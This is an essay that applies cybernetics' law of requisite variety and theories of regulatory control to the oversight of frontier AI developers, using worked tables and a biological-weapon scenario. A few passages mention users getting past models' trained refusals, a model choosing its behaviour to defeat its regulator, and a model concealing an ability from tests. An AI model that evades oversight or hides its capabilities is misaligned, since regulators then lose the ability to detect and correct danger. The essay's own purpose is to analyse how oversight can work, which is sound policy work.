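# The Capacity Gap Between AI Regulators and Frontier Developers as a Problem of Requisite Variety

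## The law of requisite variety and the bodies that oversee frontier AI

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The public bodies that oversee them have fewer experts, know less about the models and move more slowly. This shortfall is the capacity gap. A theorem from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, animals and organisations, is relevant to this gap. Under the law of requisite variety, how steady any regulator can hold the thing it regulates is limited by how many different responses it has and how much it knows.

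The European Union is an example of the gap. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission may now demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures, and fine a company €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The unit that uses these powers had 36 people, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. It oversees several companies that release new models within weeks of one another, and any new model may have an ability that nobody thought to test for. A unit in that position can fail because it has too few ways to act or because it does not know which of them to use, and the theorem measures both kinds of failure on the same scale.

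### Variety, and a game on a table

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby defined the variety of a system as the number of distinguishable states it can take. Variety is usually easier to work with as the base-2 logarithm of that number, measured in bits, so a system with 64 states has a variety of 6 bits. *Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (Girolami, Schmidt and Adesso, 2015) gives the example of the set a, a, b, c, a, c, b, b, which has eight entries but only three distinguishable ones, so its variety is the base-2 logarithm of three, about 1.6 bits.

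Which states of a system count as distinct depends on the observer. Schwaninger and Ott's *What is variety engineering and why do we need it?* gives the example of a light bulb. Someone reading by it cares whether it is on or off, while an electrician also needs to distinguish "off and intact" from "off and broken". Similarly, an official worried about biological weapons and one worried about consumer fraud will count the states of the same AI model differently, and neither count is the single correct one.

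A disturbance is an event or change that would push outcomes away from the goal if nobody responded, such as a new model that lets an amateur break into a power grid. A response is what the regulator does about the disturbance, and the two together produce an outcome. Girolami and colleagues give the example of a person stepping into the road. The driver either brakes or does nothing, and the outcome is safety or a death.

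An essential variable is a quantity that the regulator must keep within limits whatever else changes. In Ashby's example, a fencer's eyes and sword arm move constantly, but if he parries well, his blood volume stays about what it would have been without the duel. For frontier AI, the number of catastrophic incidents is an obvious candidate. Ashby took the acceptable limits as given, so his theorem does not help in deciding how many incidents are too many.

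He then turned regulation into a game. One player, D, picks a row of a table. The other player, R, sees the choice and picks a column, and the cell where the two meet is the outcome. Rows are disturbances and columns are responses. R wants to force the outcomes down to as few as possible, ideally to one good one. Take six disturbances and three responses:

| Disturbance | Response A | Response B | Response C |
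|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **a** | e | c |
| 2 | **b** | f | d |
| 3 | c | **a** | e |
| 4 | d | **b** | f |
| 5 | e | c | **a** |
| 6 | f | d | **b** |

No letter occurs twice in any column, so one response never turns two different disturbances into the same outcome. The law depends on this condition. If R plays A every time, all six outcomes occur and D has full control of the result. R can cut the outcomes to two by choosing the cells in bold, but no strategy can cut them to one.

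The general argument is short. Let R settle on a response to each disturbance, and sort the disturbances into groups by the response they get. There are at most as many groups as there are responses, so at least one group must hold the average number of disturbances or more. Every disturbance in that group meets the same response, and by the condition each of them ends in a different outcome. Therefore:

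number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction. If V stands for variety in bits and O for the outcomes, then V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R). Ashby summarized the law as "only variety can destroy variety".

The bound is the lowest variety of outcomes that R could achieve, and an awkward table can keep R well above it. Ashby showed this with a table in which R could not reach one of the outcomes, whatever D played. Reducing the variety of outcomes also doesn't ensure that they are good. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) defined successful regulation, for the purposes of their proof, as the least possible scatter in the outcomes. By that definition, a regulator that produced the same catastrophe every time would be successful. Requisite variety is therefore necessary for regulation to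 succeed, but it guarantees very little.

Ashby held that no experiment could overturn the law, because it concerns the ways items can be arranged in a rectangular table. Only experience can show whether a given part of the world resembles such a table, and it is open to doubt whether public regulation does.

Ashby also admitted that the law is trite in small cases. A press photographer with twenty subjects at different distances and exposures obviously needs a camera with at least twenty settings. Ashby thought the law was useful in very large systems, where intuition fails, and he gave a political example. He calculated that Hitler, whose control over Germany was commonly described as total, had exactly one man-power as a regulator, though Ashby left it to the future to test whether this was true. By the same reckoning, a unit of 36 people has 36 man-power until it adds to its capacity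 through computers, informants or legal duties that make other people's work count as its own.

The regulator benefits when this condition fails. Some disturbances have no significant effect even without a response. In another of Ashby's examples, a tortoise's shell reduces a variety of blows and bites to a negligible effect on the tissue inside. If up to k different disturbances can lead to the same outcome under each response, the argument above still holds, but the minimum number of outcomes is divided by k. Measured in bits, the minimum falls by log₂ k.

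Heylighen and Joslyn, on Principia Cybernetica Web's page *The Law of Requisite Variety*, call this effect buffering. They warn against a popular version of the law, that a controller always needs at least as much variety as the things that disturb it, which is wrong because it ignores buffering. Their counterexample is a bacterium, which copes with a complicated environment although it can do little more than raise or lower the rate of its random movements. Society has buffers against AI misuse too, since spam filters, locked laboratories and ordinary computer security all absorb some of what a model might do without involving an AI regulator. How much they absorb is an empirical question, and the more they absorb, the less variety the regulator needs.

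### What the regulator knows

In Ashby's game, R always sees which row D has picked. A public regulator rarely has such direct knowledge and more often works from a report that someone else wrote. Extending the law to this case requires a measure of uncertainty, which Ashby took from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. The entropy H of a quantity is the uncertainty about its value, in bits. Entropy equals variety when all possible values are equally likely, and is lower when some are likelier than others.

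The derivation takes three steps. D, R and O now stand for the disturbance, the response and the outcome on a given occasion. H(O|R) is the average uncertainty about the outcome once the response is known.

1. Under any one response, different disturbances give different outcomes. That is the condition from the table again. So once the response is known, the outcome is exactly as uncertain as the disturbance: H(O|R) = H(D|R).
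2. Knowing the response cannot, on average, make anyone less certain of the outcome: H(O) ≥ H(O|R).
3. The uncertainty about the disturbance that remains once the response is known is the original uncertainty minus whatever the response gives away about the disturbance: H(D|R) = H(D) − I(D;R).

Chaining the three gives the general form of the law:

H(O) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R)

The last term, I(D;R), is the mutual information between disturbance and response, the number of bits that the response carries about the disturbance. Ashby wrote the same quantity as a difference of two entropies, and Girolami and colleagues use its modern name. Variety helps a regulator only to the extent that it fits its responses to the disturbance, which a simple count of responses doesn't show. An agency that chose its responses at random would have plenty of variety but would achieve nothing with it, because its choices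 would carry no information about what had gone wrong.

The number of responses a regulator has and what it can observe both limit I(D;R). A regulator with eight responses can treat at most eight cases differently, which limits I(D;R) to 3 bits. If a regulator learns of disturbances only through reports, its responses cannot carry more information about the disturbances than the reports did. Ashby called these limits motor and sensory restriction. A ship with a stuck rudder has motor restriction, and a driver behind a rain-covered windscreen has sensory restriction.

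A regulator's control is limited by the smaller of two capacities, how much information it can take in and how much it can send out. One of Ashby's exercises has a general who gets his intelligence from ten signallers, each of whom sends 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day at 2 bits a letter. The general dictates his orders at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours a day. He therefore receives 576,000 bits a day and sends out 360,000. Ten more signallers would not improve his control of the battle, because he needs a faster way to give orders.

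Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* later proved a related limit for physical control systems. Each bit that a controller gathers about a system adds at most one bit to the largest entropy reduction it could have achieved acting blind. Acting blind can still reduce entropy because a single action can sometimes push many different states into one, without the controller needing any information. A blanket ban, where people obey it, works roughly this way. In Ashby's strict game, the condition on the columns rules out such actions.

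### Sixty-four disturbances

Suppose a regulator faces 64 equally likely disturbances (6 bits) and has 8 responses (3 bits). It learns about disturbances from developers' reports, which carry 2 bits. In the simplest case, each report places the disturbance in one of four groups of 16. The responses could carry 3 bits about the disturbances, but the reports supply only 2. The uncertainty in the outcomes is therefore at least 6 − 2 = 4 bits, so at least 16 different outcomes remain possible.

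Counting by hand gives the same answer. The regulator knows only which group a disturbance belongs to, so it has to give all 16 disturbances in a group the same response, and those 16 disturbances then lead to 16 different outcomes. Because the regulator can tell only four situations apart, half of its eight responses are of no use.

Changing one quantity at a time shows where the limit lies:

| Disturbances | Responses | Information in the reports | Fewest possible outcomes |
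|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 2 bits | 16 |
| 64 | 64 | 2 bits | 16 |
| 64 | 8 | 3 bits | 8 |
| 64 | 8 | 6 bits | 8 |
| 64 | 64 | 6 bits | 1 |
| 16 | 8 | 2 bits | 4 |

Going from 8 responses to 64 doesn't help the regulator unless the reports also improve. One more bit of information in the reports halves the number of possible outcomes. After that, even perfect reports make no further difference until the regulator has more responses. Full control, meaning a single outcome, requires 64 responses and reports that identify every disturbance.

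The last row leaves the regulator unchanged and cuts the disturbances from 64 to 16, or 4 bits. The reports carry 2 bits of information, so 2 bits of uncertainty remain, which is 4 outcomes. This calculation assumes that the reports still carry 2 bits about the remaining disturbances, as they would if four were left in each of the original groups. If all 16 came from one group, every report would be the same and would carry no information. The regulator would then face 16 possible outcomes, as many as before the cut.

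### Amplifiers and attenuators

Stafford Beer, who applied cybernetics to management, concluded in *The Viable System Model* (1989) that when a regulator has too little variety, one must attenuate the variety of what it regulates, amplify the regulator's own, or do both. Schwaninger and Ott trace the name for this work, variety engineering, to a book Beer published in 1979.

An amplifier increases the variety a regulator can perceive or produce. In the example, better reports and additional responses are amplifiers. An attenuator reduces the variety reaching the regulator, by filtering it or by forbidding some of it, as in the cut from 64 disturbances to 16.

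An amplifier in the wrong place is wasted. Beer illustrated this with psychiatry, Ashby's own profession. Psychiatrists have a vast number of names for mental illnesses but only a handful of treatments, so finer diagnosis doesn't help them manage the illness, because every patient still gets one of the same few therapies. This corresponds to the row of the table with perfect reports and eight responses. A regulator that received excellent technical filings from every developer but could only respond with a fine would be in much the same position.

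Some attenuators need hardly any inspectors. Schwaninger and Ott describe Beer's example of a factory that draws clean water from a river and discharges dirty water downstream. The authority that regulates the factory faces a practically unlimited number of ways to pollute. If the two pipes are reversed, so that the factory has to draw its water from below its own outlet, it will keep its discharge clean out of self-interest. Schwaninger and Ott put the variety that the authority still has to deal with at roughly one. They present this as an ideal type that may not carry over to a real river, and a factory could purify the water at its intake and go on polluting everyone else's. But the example shows that a rule can save a regulator a lot of work by changing the firm's incentives.

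Attenuation by filtering is riskier than attenuation by forbidding, at least for a public body. A company that finds its market too complex can serve one segment and ignore the rest, which is among the attenuations that Schwaninger and Ott recommend. A regulator that likewise stops looking at 48 of its 64 disturbances has less work, but if those 48 continue, they still produce outcomes, and nobody chooses a response to them. The gain in the last row of the table is real only if the other 48 disturbances stop or were already harmless. A rule that exempts small models from oversight, for example, is a good attenuator if small models are safe, but otherwise it leaves the regulator unaware of the risks they pose.

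### The public bodies

As of December 2026, the most important regulators and testing bodies for frontier AI are quite different kinds of institution. The EU AI Office is part of the EU's executive, and the European Commission describes it as the enforcer of the rules for general-purpose models. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are safety institutes, government bodies that test and study advanced models, usually without the power to sanction developers. In California, New York and Illinois, state agencies and law officers enforce, or are preparing to enforce, their states' statutes on frontier developers.

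## Regulation as a control system: standards, detectors and effectors

The European Commission can fine a developer, while the UK AI Security Institute can test a model but cannot punish anyone. Scholars of government compare bodies with such different powers using a vocabulary that owes much to cybernetics. In *Regulating the Public Sector*, the legal scholar Colin Scott writes that two British scholars of public administration, Andrew Dunsire and Christopher Hood, borrowed from Stafford Beer's writing on management.

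### Detectors, effectors and four resources

Hood's *Tools of Government* (1983) divides a government's tools into detectors, which take in information, and effectors, which act on the world outside. It also sorts the tools by which of four resources they draw on. ICTlogy (2007) defines these resources in notes on a lecture by Helen Margetts, who wrote a later book on the tools with Hood. Nodality is a position at the centre of social and information networks. Authority is the legal power to demand, forbid, guarantee or adjudicate. Treasure is money, or anything else the government can exchange. Organisation is a stock of people, buildings and equipment that the government can use to act directly.

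Each resource can supply both detectors and effectors, as Page and McLean (2025), in *Christopher Hood*, explain in their memoir of him. For frontier AI, the eight combinations might look like this:

| Resource | As a detector | As an effector |
|---|---|---|
| Nodality | Researchers bring a safety institute the flaws they find, without being asked | The institute publishes a warning about a model |
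| Authority | A regulator orders a developer to hand over test results | A regulator orders the developer to correct the model |
| Treasure | A government pays a reward for each reported flaw | A government buys only models that meet its security standard |
| Organisation | Government scientists test a model on their own computers | Government engineers repair the hospital software that a model could attack |

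A safety institute works mainly through nodality and organisation. It can find a problem and publicise it, but if the developer does not act, the institute has to persuade another body to use its authority. In Ashby's terms, this is a motor restriction. A state law officer can have a sensory restriction instead, with a statute to enforce but no staff who can test a model.

According to Page and McLean, Hood asked whether collecting and displaying tools was any more useful than collecting stamps. He answered that the scheme probably had little practical use beyond making sense of complexity and perhaps getting policymakers to think a bit more about what they were doing. That assessment seems right, because an agency could have a tool in all eight cells of the table and still respond to every problem by sending the same letter.

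### Three components, none of them optional

A control system needs a standard as well as a detector and an effector, because someone has to decide which readings call for action. *The Government of Risk* (Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin, 2004; first published 2001) therefore analyses a regulatory regime as three components: standard setting, information gathering and behaviour modification. Standard setting defines what is acceptable. In *Regulation in the Age of Governance*, Scott describes how the components connect. Monitoring produces a perception of what is going on, someone compares that perception with the standard, and a gap between them triggers action to close it. In a heating system, the dial sets the standard, the thermometer measures the temperature and the boiler changes it.

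A regulatory regime fails if it lacks a standard, a detector or an effector. *Controlling the New Media*, a study of early internet regulation by Andrew Murray and Scott, describes one such failure. Several jurisdictions had rules against unsolicited e-mail, but senders could hide behind anonymous messaging services, and Murray and Scott judged the rules impotent against senders nobody could trace. These regimes had standards and penalties but no working detector.

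The other example concerns cybersquatters, who registered internet addresses such as disney.com to sell them to the trade mark owners. Other internet users agreed that this was wrong and could easily see who was doing it, but their disapproval had no effect on a cybersquatter's everyday life, and court orders were hard to enforce across borders. The regime lacked an effector until the bodies that ran the address system required everyone who registered a name to agree by contract to a dispute procedure. The later version of that procedure used cheap online arbitration, which worked wherever the parties lived. Critics complained that it favoured trade mark owners, so the standard was still disputed even after the regime had an effector.

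Suppose a safety institute finds that a model raises an amateur's success rate at a hazardous laboratory task from 10 to 25 percent, but no standard defines how large an increase is too large. Even if the measurement is excellent, nobody can say whether the developer has done anything wrong, and an official with the power to stop the release has no grounds for doing so.

A strong component cannot make up for a missing one. If a regulator has no detectors, or only one response, then the mutual information between disturbances and responses, I(D;R) in Ashby's law, is zero, and outcomes are at least as uncertain as the disturbances. A regulator without a standard might match its responses to the disturbances perfectly and still hold the outcome steady at a level nobody would have chosen.

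A single body rarely handles all three components. Scott calls the United States rather exceptional in how often it delegates them all to one agency. In most rich democracies, legislatures write the rules, a mixture of departments, agencies and private bodies monitors compliance, and courts keep the formal power to punish. The control loop can break at each handover. For example, a court hearing a criminal case against a firm will want proof of intent and proof beyond reasonable doubt because criminal law requires them, whether or not they help the regime reduce the risk it was built for.

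Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin studied nine British regimes, listed in Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review*, including the control of dangerous dogs, of radon gas in homes and of pesticide residues in drinking water. The regimes differed a great deal, even though all were in one country. Different factors could also shape different parts of the same regime, so the reason its standards were strict might not explain why its inspections were lax. A single grade for how strictly a country regulates AI would not show these differences between parts of a regime. A country might have demanding rules for developers and large fines but so few inspectors that the fines would rarely matter.

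A government can also depend on the regulated firms for all three components. Dunsire (1994), in *Rigging the arena*, observed that where technology is sophisticated, government often relies on the firms it wants to regulate for the expertise to know what rules to make, the means to detect departures from them, and the sanctions to enforce them. Dunsire was writing about industry in general, but the description closely fits a frontier developer that writes its own safety thresholds, runs its own tests and decides by itself whether to delay a release. Such a regime has all three components, but the firm supplies them and could withdraw any of them.

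### Hierarchy, competition, community and design

State agencies are only one source of control. The American lawyer Lawrence Lessig had argued in 1999 that law, markets, social norms and architecture all regulate behaviour, where architecture includes both concrete bollards and software code. Murray and Scott thought that Lessig's categories dealt mainly with standards and neglected the other two components. They renamed the four bases of control and set out how each of them performs all three functions:

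| Basis of control | Standard | Information | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | Law or other formal rules | Monitoring by agencies or third parties | Enforcement |
| Competition | The ratio of price to quality | Scattered buyers watch what they get | The sum of buyers' decisions |
| Community | Social norms | People deal with one another | Disapproval and ostracism |
| Design | Features built into a product or system | The features meet their surroundings | The same features work by themselves |

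Hierarchy, competition, community and design all already act on AI developers. A statute with fines is an example of hierarchy. Business customers exert control through competition when they abandon a model because it leaks their data, and researchers exert it through community when they refuse to work for a reckless company. A model that its developer has trained to refuse certain requests is an example of design.

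Any of the four can operate alone or in combination, which gives four pure forms and eleven hybrids. Murray and Scott argue that hybrids are the normal case. The arbitration scheme for internet addresses joined hierarchy to community by giving formal force to a norm that users already held. Britain's auction of licences for third-generation mobile networks joined hierarchy to competition. Officials did not know what the licences were worth or which firms would use them best, and they were supposed to learn this from the bidding. The auction raised £22 billion, far more than the government had expected. But by the time Murray and Scott wrote, the German regulator was ready to let licence holders share the cost of building networks, which changed the conditions under which they had bid. Murray and Scott concluded that the competitive element had generally been less than successful. Competition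 can act as a detector for a regulator that lacks knowledge, but the information it provides may be poor.

Design is attractive to an understaffed regulator because some design controls need no staff once they are in place. A parking bollard stops cars without a warden. But somebody still has to decide where the bollard goes, and people may find a way round it. In 1996 the film industry adopted an encryption system for DVDs, and hackers broke it in 1999. A film studio then won injunctions in the United States against people who distributed the decryption program, but it remained available on hundreds of sites elsewhere. The industry changed the code, and the hackers wrote stronger decryption programs. Users similarly try to get past the refusals that developers train into their models, so those refusals need continual repair.

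Murray and Scott explicitly cite the law of requisite variety as the formal expression of the argument that varied activities need an equal or greater variety of bases for control. Stated that strongly, the argument leaves out buffering, as does the popular version of the law. It also treats forms of regulation as if they were the responses Ashby counted, which a regulator can choose between after a disturbance arrives. Fifteen forms of regulation would amount to about 3.9 bits if a government could switch among them case by case, but it can't, because a legal regime or a professional norm takes years to build and then stays in place.

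A better reason to want several bases of control is that customers, professional communities and built-in safeguards each have their own detectors and effectors, and can deal with many disturbances before any official hears of them. They work as extra regulators or as buffers, so the public agency needs only enough variety to handle what gets past them. This supports Murray and Scott's practical conclusion that the central task of hierarchy is to steer the other forms of control. They add that their scheme is not a toolkit, because a control that one group accepts may provoke resistance in another.

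### Tipping the balance

Many areas of social life police themselves because one side can gain only at the expense of another, so the other has a reason to keep it in check. Employers and trade unions are the standard example. *Manipulating Social Tensions* (Dunsire, 1993) proposes that governments can steer by intervening in such a contest to shift the point of balance while leaving the contest going. Dunsire called this "collibration", a word he had invented a few years earlier, and compared it to the traditional butcher's thumb on the scales.

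This arrangement is attractive in terms of requisite variety because the two opponents supply most of the variety themselves, by watching each other and responding to each other's moves. The government needs only enough knowledge and leverage to help one side or hinder the other, rather than a response to every move either side makes.

Dunsire distinguished three forms, each of which has a possible use in AI policy:

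- Canalizing changes the rules of the contest. A legislature could require developers to prove that they took reasonable care when someone sues them over harm from a model.
- Biasing leaves the rules alone and alters the position of one party, for example by giving insurers the results of government safety tests.
- Formalizing brings parties who were not talking into discussion. A government could convene AI developers and the companies that make DNA to order, so that they agree on how to report suspicious customers.

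His longest case comes from German health care, where associations of doctors bargain over fees with public insurance funds. By the 1970s the doctors had the stronger bargaining position, partly because the funds were fragmented and competed with one another. To contain costs, the government wrote clauses into health bills that reduced the differences between the funds and so strengthened their solidarity against the doctors. The doctors eventually accepted a cap on total fees, but health costs as a whole did not fall.

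Collibration requires few government resources, because the parties police each other, and the government does not have to specify an exact standard. But Dunsire acknowledged that its effects are hard to control. A government can push the balance in one direction without knowing how far it will move, and if it misunderstands the contest, its intervention can have the opposite effect. The British government required secret ballots before strikes because it believed union members were less militant than their leaders, but the unions turned the ballots into campaigns that mobilised support.

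The more serious restriction for AI is that collibration needs opposing forces that are already roughly equal and pull back against each other. Dunsire excluded processes that feed on themselves, such as arms races. Rivalry between developers to release stronger models looks more like an arms race than wage bargaining, since each release gives the others a reason to hurry. Collibration suits disputes between developers and their insurers, customers or suppliers much better. Even there, it shifts the average outcome by an unknown amount, which is weak protection against events that must not happen even once.

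### Beer's model and the Chilean experiment

Beer's viable system model is a more ambitious design for control with limited variety. It describes how an organisation can survive in surroundings far more complicated than its managers can follow. Operating units deal with most disturbances themselves and pass upwards only what they cannot handle. Other parts of the organisation coordinate the units, manage them as a whole, study the outside world and the future, and set policy. The pattern repeats at each level, so a factory is a viable system inside a firm, and the firm is one inside an industry.

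Two features of the model are relevant to a public regulator. Managers supplement the units' routine reports by occasionally inspecting operations directly, through a separate audit channel. The model also separates studying the future from running current business. An AI regulator that assigned all its staff to this year's filings would have nobody to work out what next year's models might do.

Beer meant the model to apply to governments as well as companies. In the preface to the second edition of his book on it, *Brain of the Firm*, he wrote that the apparent limitation to "the firm" had been too restrictive even in 1972, because applications to government were already under way. The largest of these was in Chile, where Salvador Allende's socialist government was taking over much of the country's industry. Beer arrived on 4 November 1971 and met Allende eight days later, according to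 Cabinet (2012). The resulting project, Cybersyn, was meant to manage the economy in close to real time with one mainframe computer and a network of telex machines, which sent typed messages over telephone-style lines.

The control loop began in the factories, where people measured each day's performance and compared it with what the plant could achieve with its existing resources and what it could achieve if investment removed the bottlenecks. Software then searched the figures for significant changes. Under the plan, a plant would have some time to solve its own problem before an alert went to the level above, so ministers would see only problems that the factories and their immediate managers had failed to solve.

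*Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, Medina's (2011) history of the project, records that Chile never completely implemented Cybersyn. The military coup of 11 September 1973 ended it along with the government. The project therefore doesn't show whether a state can govern by Beer's model. Beer's later work in Latin America gives a little more evidence. *Beyond Project Cybersyn* reports promising results in Uruguay and Colombia, and failures in Mexico and Venezuela that it attributes to political instability or systemic corruption. These causes lie outside the control system, and better-arranged information channels would probably not have removed them.

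Chile's position also differed from an AI regulator's because Cybersyn was meant to regulate industry that the state already owned (Medina, 2006, *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation*). The government could in principle replace a manager or move supplies from one plant to another. A regulator of frontier AI stands outside the firms, which have their own owners and aims. If it lets the firms absorb most disturbances, as Beer's model recommends, it also has to ask whether they will report bad news that would cost them money.

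### Three strategies

When technology grows more complicated, a regulator can respond in three broad ways. It can increase its own variety, reduce the complexity it permits, or use meta-regulation, which means regulating how firms regulate themselves. A government can use all three at once, and each has a characteristic drawback.

More regulatory variety usually means more rules and more bodies to apply them. An AI system that helps diagnose patients may fall under rules for AI, medical devices and personal data. Together, the authorities enforcing these rules can respond to more kinds of failure than any one could alone. They can also contradict one another, leave a company unsure which rule takes precedence, and impose costs that are much harder for small companies to bear than for large ones. The extra responses improve control only if the authorities coordinate them.

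A government might reduce the complexity it permits by forbidding developers to connect certain models to automated laboratories, or by limiting how many hazardous capabilities one product may combine. The remaining activity is easier to oversee, and the rules can be shorter. But these restrictions also prevent any useful work the forbidden combinations would have done, which is hard to estimate in advance because nobody is allowed to try them.

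Meta-regulation typically relies on general principles, which can last longer than detailed instructions when the technology changes quickly. The Martens Clause of 1899, a well-known example from international law, provides that where the written laws of war contain no specific rule, people remain under the protection of the laws of humanity and the requirements of public conscience. This principle covers weapons that nobody had imagined in 1899, but it doesn't select a response to any particular weapon, and it can still leave unusual cases uncovered. Somebody has to interpret the principle each time, and the variety comes from the interpreter. If the interpreter is the developer's own safety staff, the regulator gains variety only to the extent that those staff are competent and free to act on their judgment.

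### One risk, all the way round

Suppose a developer has trained a model that can guide someone with basic laboratory skills in making a biological weapon. The essential variable is the number of attacks, and the goal is to keep it at zero.

The standard will probably come from both the legislature and the developer. The legislature imposes a broad duty to assess and limit severe risks. The developer's safety framework, its written rules for handling those risks, then turns the duty into something its staff can test. Some of the duty's meaning can be lost in this step. For example, a framework might require extra safeguards once a model gives a novice "substantial" help, and two companies could read that word quite differently. A public body that has not set its own threshold has little basis for saying that either company is wrong.

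The developer tests the model before release, and a safety institute may test it too. After release, software scans conversations for signs of misuse. Each of these detectors can miss the danger. A written virology exam measures what the model knows but not how much it helps a person working in a laboratory. A student and a would-be attacker may ask the same question in the same words, and if a detector cannot tell them apart, the developer has to treat them alike. If the attacker has downloaded the model and runs it privately, the developer cannot see the conversations.

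A reading that shows danger still has to reach someone who can act, and organisations do not pass on awkward information neutrally. *Risk regulation under pressure* (Hood and Rothstein, 2001) found that blame avoidance did much to shape how British risk regulators responded to demands for more openness. For example, a 1997 law required the police to keep records on released child sex offenders, which made the police and other agencies easier to blame if an offender struck again. The agencies shared more information, which helped them manage the risk, but they also spread responsibility across several bodies and adopted written checklists that officials could use as a defence if something went wrong. By analogy, an AI company or agency that has to record evidence of biological risk may produce a document that shows everyone followed the procedure but gives an outsider little information about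 how dangerous the model is.

Several parties can act on a clear warning. The developer can retrain the model, block certain topics, restrict them to vetted scientists or postpone the release. The European Commission can order corrective measures. A safety institute without legal powers can only report its findings and press others to respond. Timing matters because once the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, no order can recall the copies.

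These losses compound across the control loop, which can be roughly modeled as five steps: the test detects the capability, the staff report it plainly, someone judges that it crosses the threshold, the report reaches a body with the power to act, and that body acts in time. If each step has a 90 percent chance of success, independently of the others, the whole loop succeeds about 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). Making any one step perfectly reliable raises that only to about 66 percent.

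A second loop helps more. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers and refuse dangerous requests, whatever the AI developer does. If that loop were also 59 percent reliable and failed independently of the first, at least one of the two would work about 83 percent of the time. The gain would be smaller if one event could defeat both, for example if the attacker could also use the model to learn how to get an order past the screening.

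## Whether a regulator must match the firms it regulates

A pessimistic argument about AI regulation holds that frontier developers have more variety than their regulators, so by the law of requisite variety regulation must fail. Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. A developer can do more different things than its regulator can do in response.
2. Everything a developer can do is a disturbance that needs an answer.
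3. No single response works against more than one disturbance.
4. The goal is so exact that only one outcome will satisfy it.

If all four premises were true, the conclusion would follow. The premise that developers can do more things than regulators can is hard to dispute, but the others are often false. Rejecting them doesn't make regulation easy, because a developer or a model may choose its behaviour to defeat the regulator, and the argument leaves that possibility out.

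### What counts as a disturbance

Ashby counted as disturbances only events that threaten an essential variable, and most of what an AI company does threatens none. Changing its prices, redesigning its app or opening offices doesn't make a catastrophe more or less likely. Suppose a company could train its next model in about a million different ways, which is 20 bits of variety, but these versions pose only eight kinds of danger. The regulator then faces 3 bits of disturbance.

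One of Ashby's exercises concerns an insect that faces ten dangers, any of which may be present or absent in a given second. Its optic nerve has a hundred fibres, each carrying 20 bits a second, so it can carry 2,000 bits a second. Signalling which dangers are present takes only 10. The meadow has far more variety than the insect does, but only those ten dangers threaten its life.

The same way of counting can also make the problem larger. Ten dangers that can occur in any combination produce 1,024 cases, and some of the dangers do not come from the developer. Thieves may steal a model, and customers may find uses for it that its makers never considered. Comparing the regulator's variety with the company's can therefore overstate or understate the regulator's task. Somebody also has to sort the million versions into eight kinds, which nobody can do reliably while models have abilities that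 their developers have not discovered.

### One response to many disturbances

Ashby set aside tables in which an outcome repeats within a column, because they made the regulator's game "too easy to be of interest". That was reasonable for someone looking for a theorem, but a regulator should be looking for exactly those tables. In the next one, a regulator has three targeted responses and one blunt one:

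| The new model can | Block biology questions | Delay until software makers fix the flaws | Restrict voice cloning | Halt the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| help make a pathogen | safe, in use | epidemic | epidemic | safe, not in use |
| break into hospital networks | break-ins | safe, in use | break-ins | safe, not in use |
| imitate anyone's voice | fraud | fraud | safe, in use | safe, not in use |
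| do none of these | safe, in use | safe, in use | safe, in use | safe, not in use |

Ashby's condition holds for the three dangerous models and the three targeted responses, since no outcome repeats within a column. A regulator that wants every model to be both safe and in use needs all three responses and must know which danger it faces. If it instead halts every release, the outcome never varies. It then needs only one response and no knowledge of the danger, so the mutual information between disturbance and response is zero.

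The harmless model in the bottom row shows what this costs. Suppose 20 models are due for release in a year. One would do €10 billion of damage, and each of the other 19 would bring the public €200 million of benefit. Halting all 20 avoids the €10 billion and forgoes €3.8 billion, so on these invented figures it is better than doing nothing. If the dangerous model would do only €2 billion of damage, halting everything costs more than it saves. A regulator that could pick out the dangerous model would avoid the damage and keep the benefit of the other 19. The €3.8 billion is lost only because the regulator can't tell which model is dangerous, so a perfect test would be worth at most that much.

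Norman and Bar-Yam (2016), in *Special Operations Forces*, describe the same trade-off in general terms. They extend Ashby's law to disturbances of different sizes and argue that a system needs enough variety at each scale. Large, coordinated action requires many parts to move together, so they are less free to respond to small local differences. In their comparison, muscles cannot remove a bacterium without destroying healthy tissue too. A general halt similarly blocks safe models along with dangerous ones. It also works only at release, so it does nothing about a model that thieves have already copied or that the company uses internally.

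In *The Status of Requisite Variety*, Dewhurst (1991) called the law a limited tautology and warned that treating it as an empirical truth may cause people to miss options when they design controllers. The warning is the more useful point, because someone who assumes that every danger needs its own response will not look for a response that covers several.

### A goal that needs few distinctions

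Ashby explained goals with the example of a mouse escaping from a cat. The mouse counts as alive whatever its posture, whichever way it faces, and whether it has two ears or one. When a goal only divides outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable, the regulator doesn't need a different response for each disturbance. It needs only as many responses as there are in the smallest set that contains an acceptable one for every disturbance.

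In another of his exercises, a butler expects one of three guests. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar contains whisky, gin and sherry. Two of these are enough, because the butler can serve sherry to either man and gin to Mrs B without having to tell Mr A from Mr C.

A regulator needs only one response to the four models in the table if its sole goal is to prevent harm, but it needs three if the public must also be able to use the models. Legislators who ask for both safety and innovation are therefore asking for a regulator with more variety, whether or not they give it the means to achieve that.

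A coarse goal also reduces how much the regulator has to find out. If one release in 20 is dangerous, learning whether a particular model is dangerous takes about 0.29 bits on average. But bits measure only how many possibilities there are and how likely each one is, not how hard it is to tell them apart. For example, whether a model is concealing an ability is a yes-or-no question, but existing tests may all fail to answer it.

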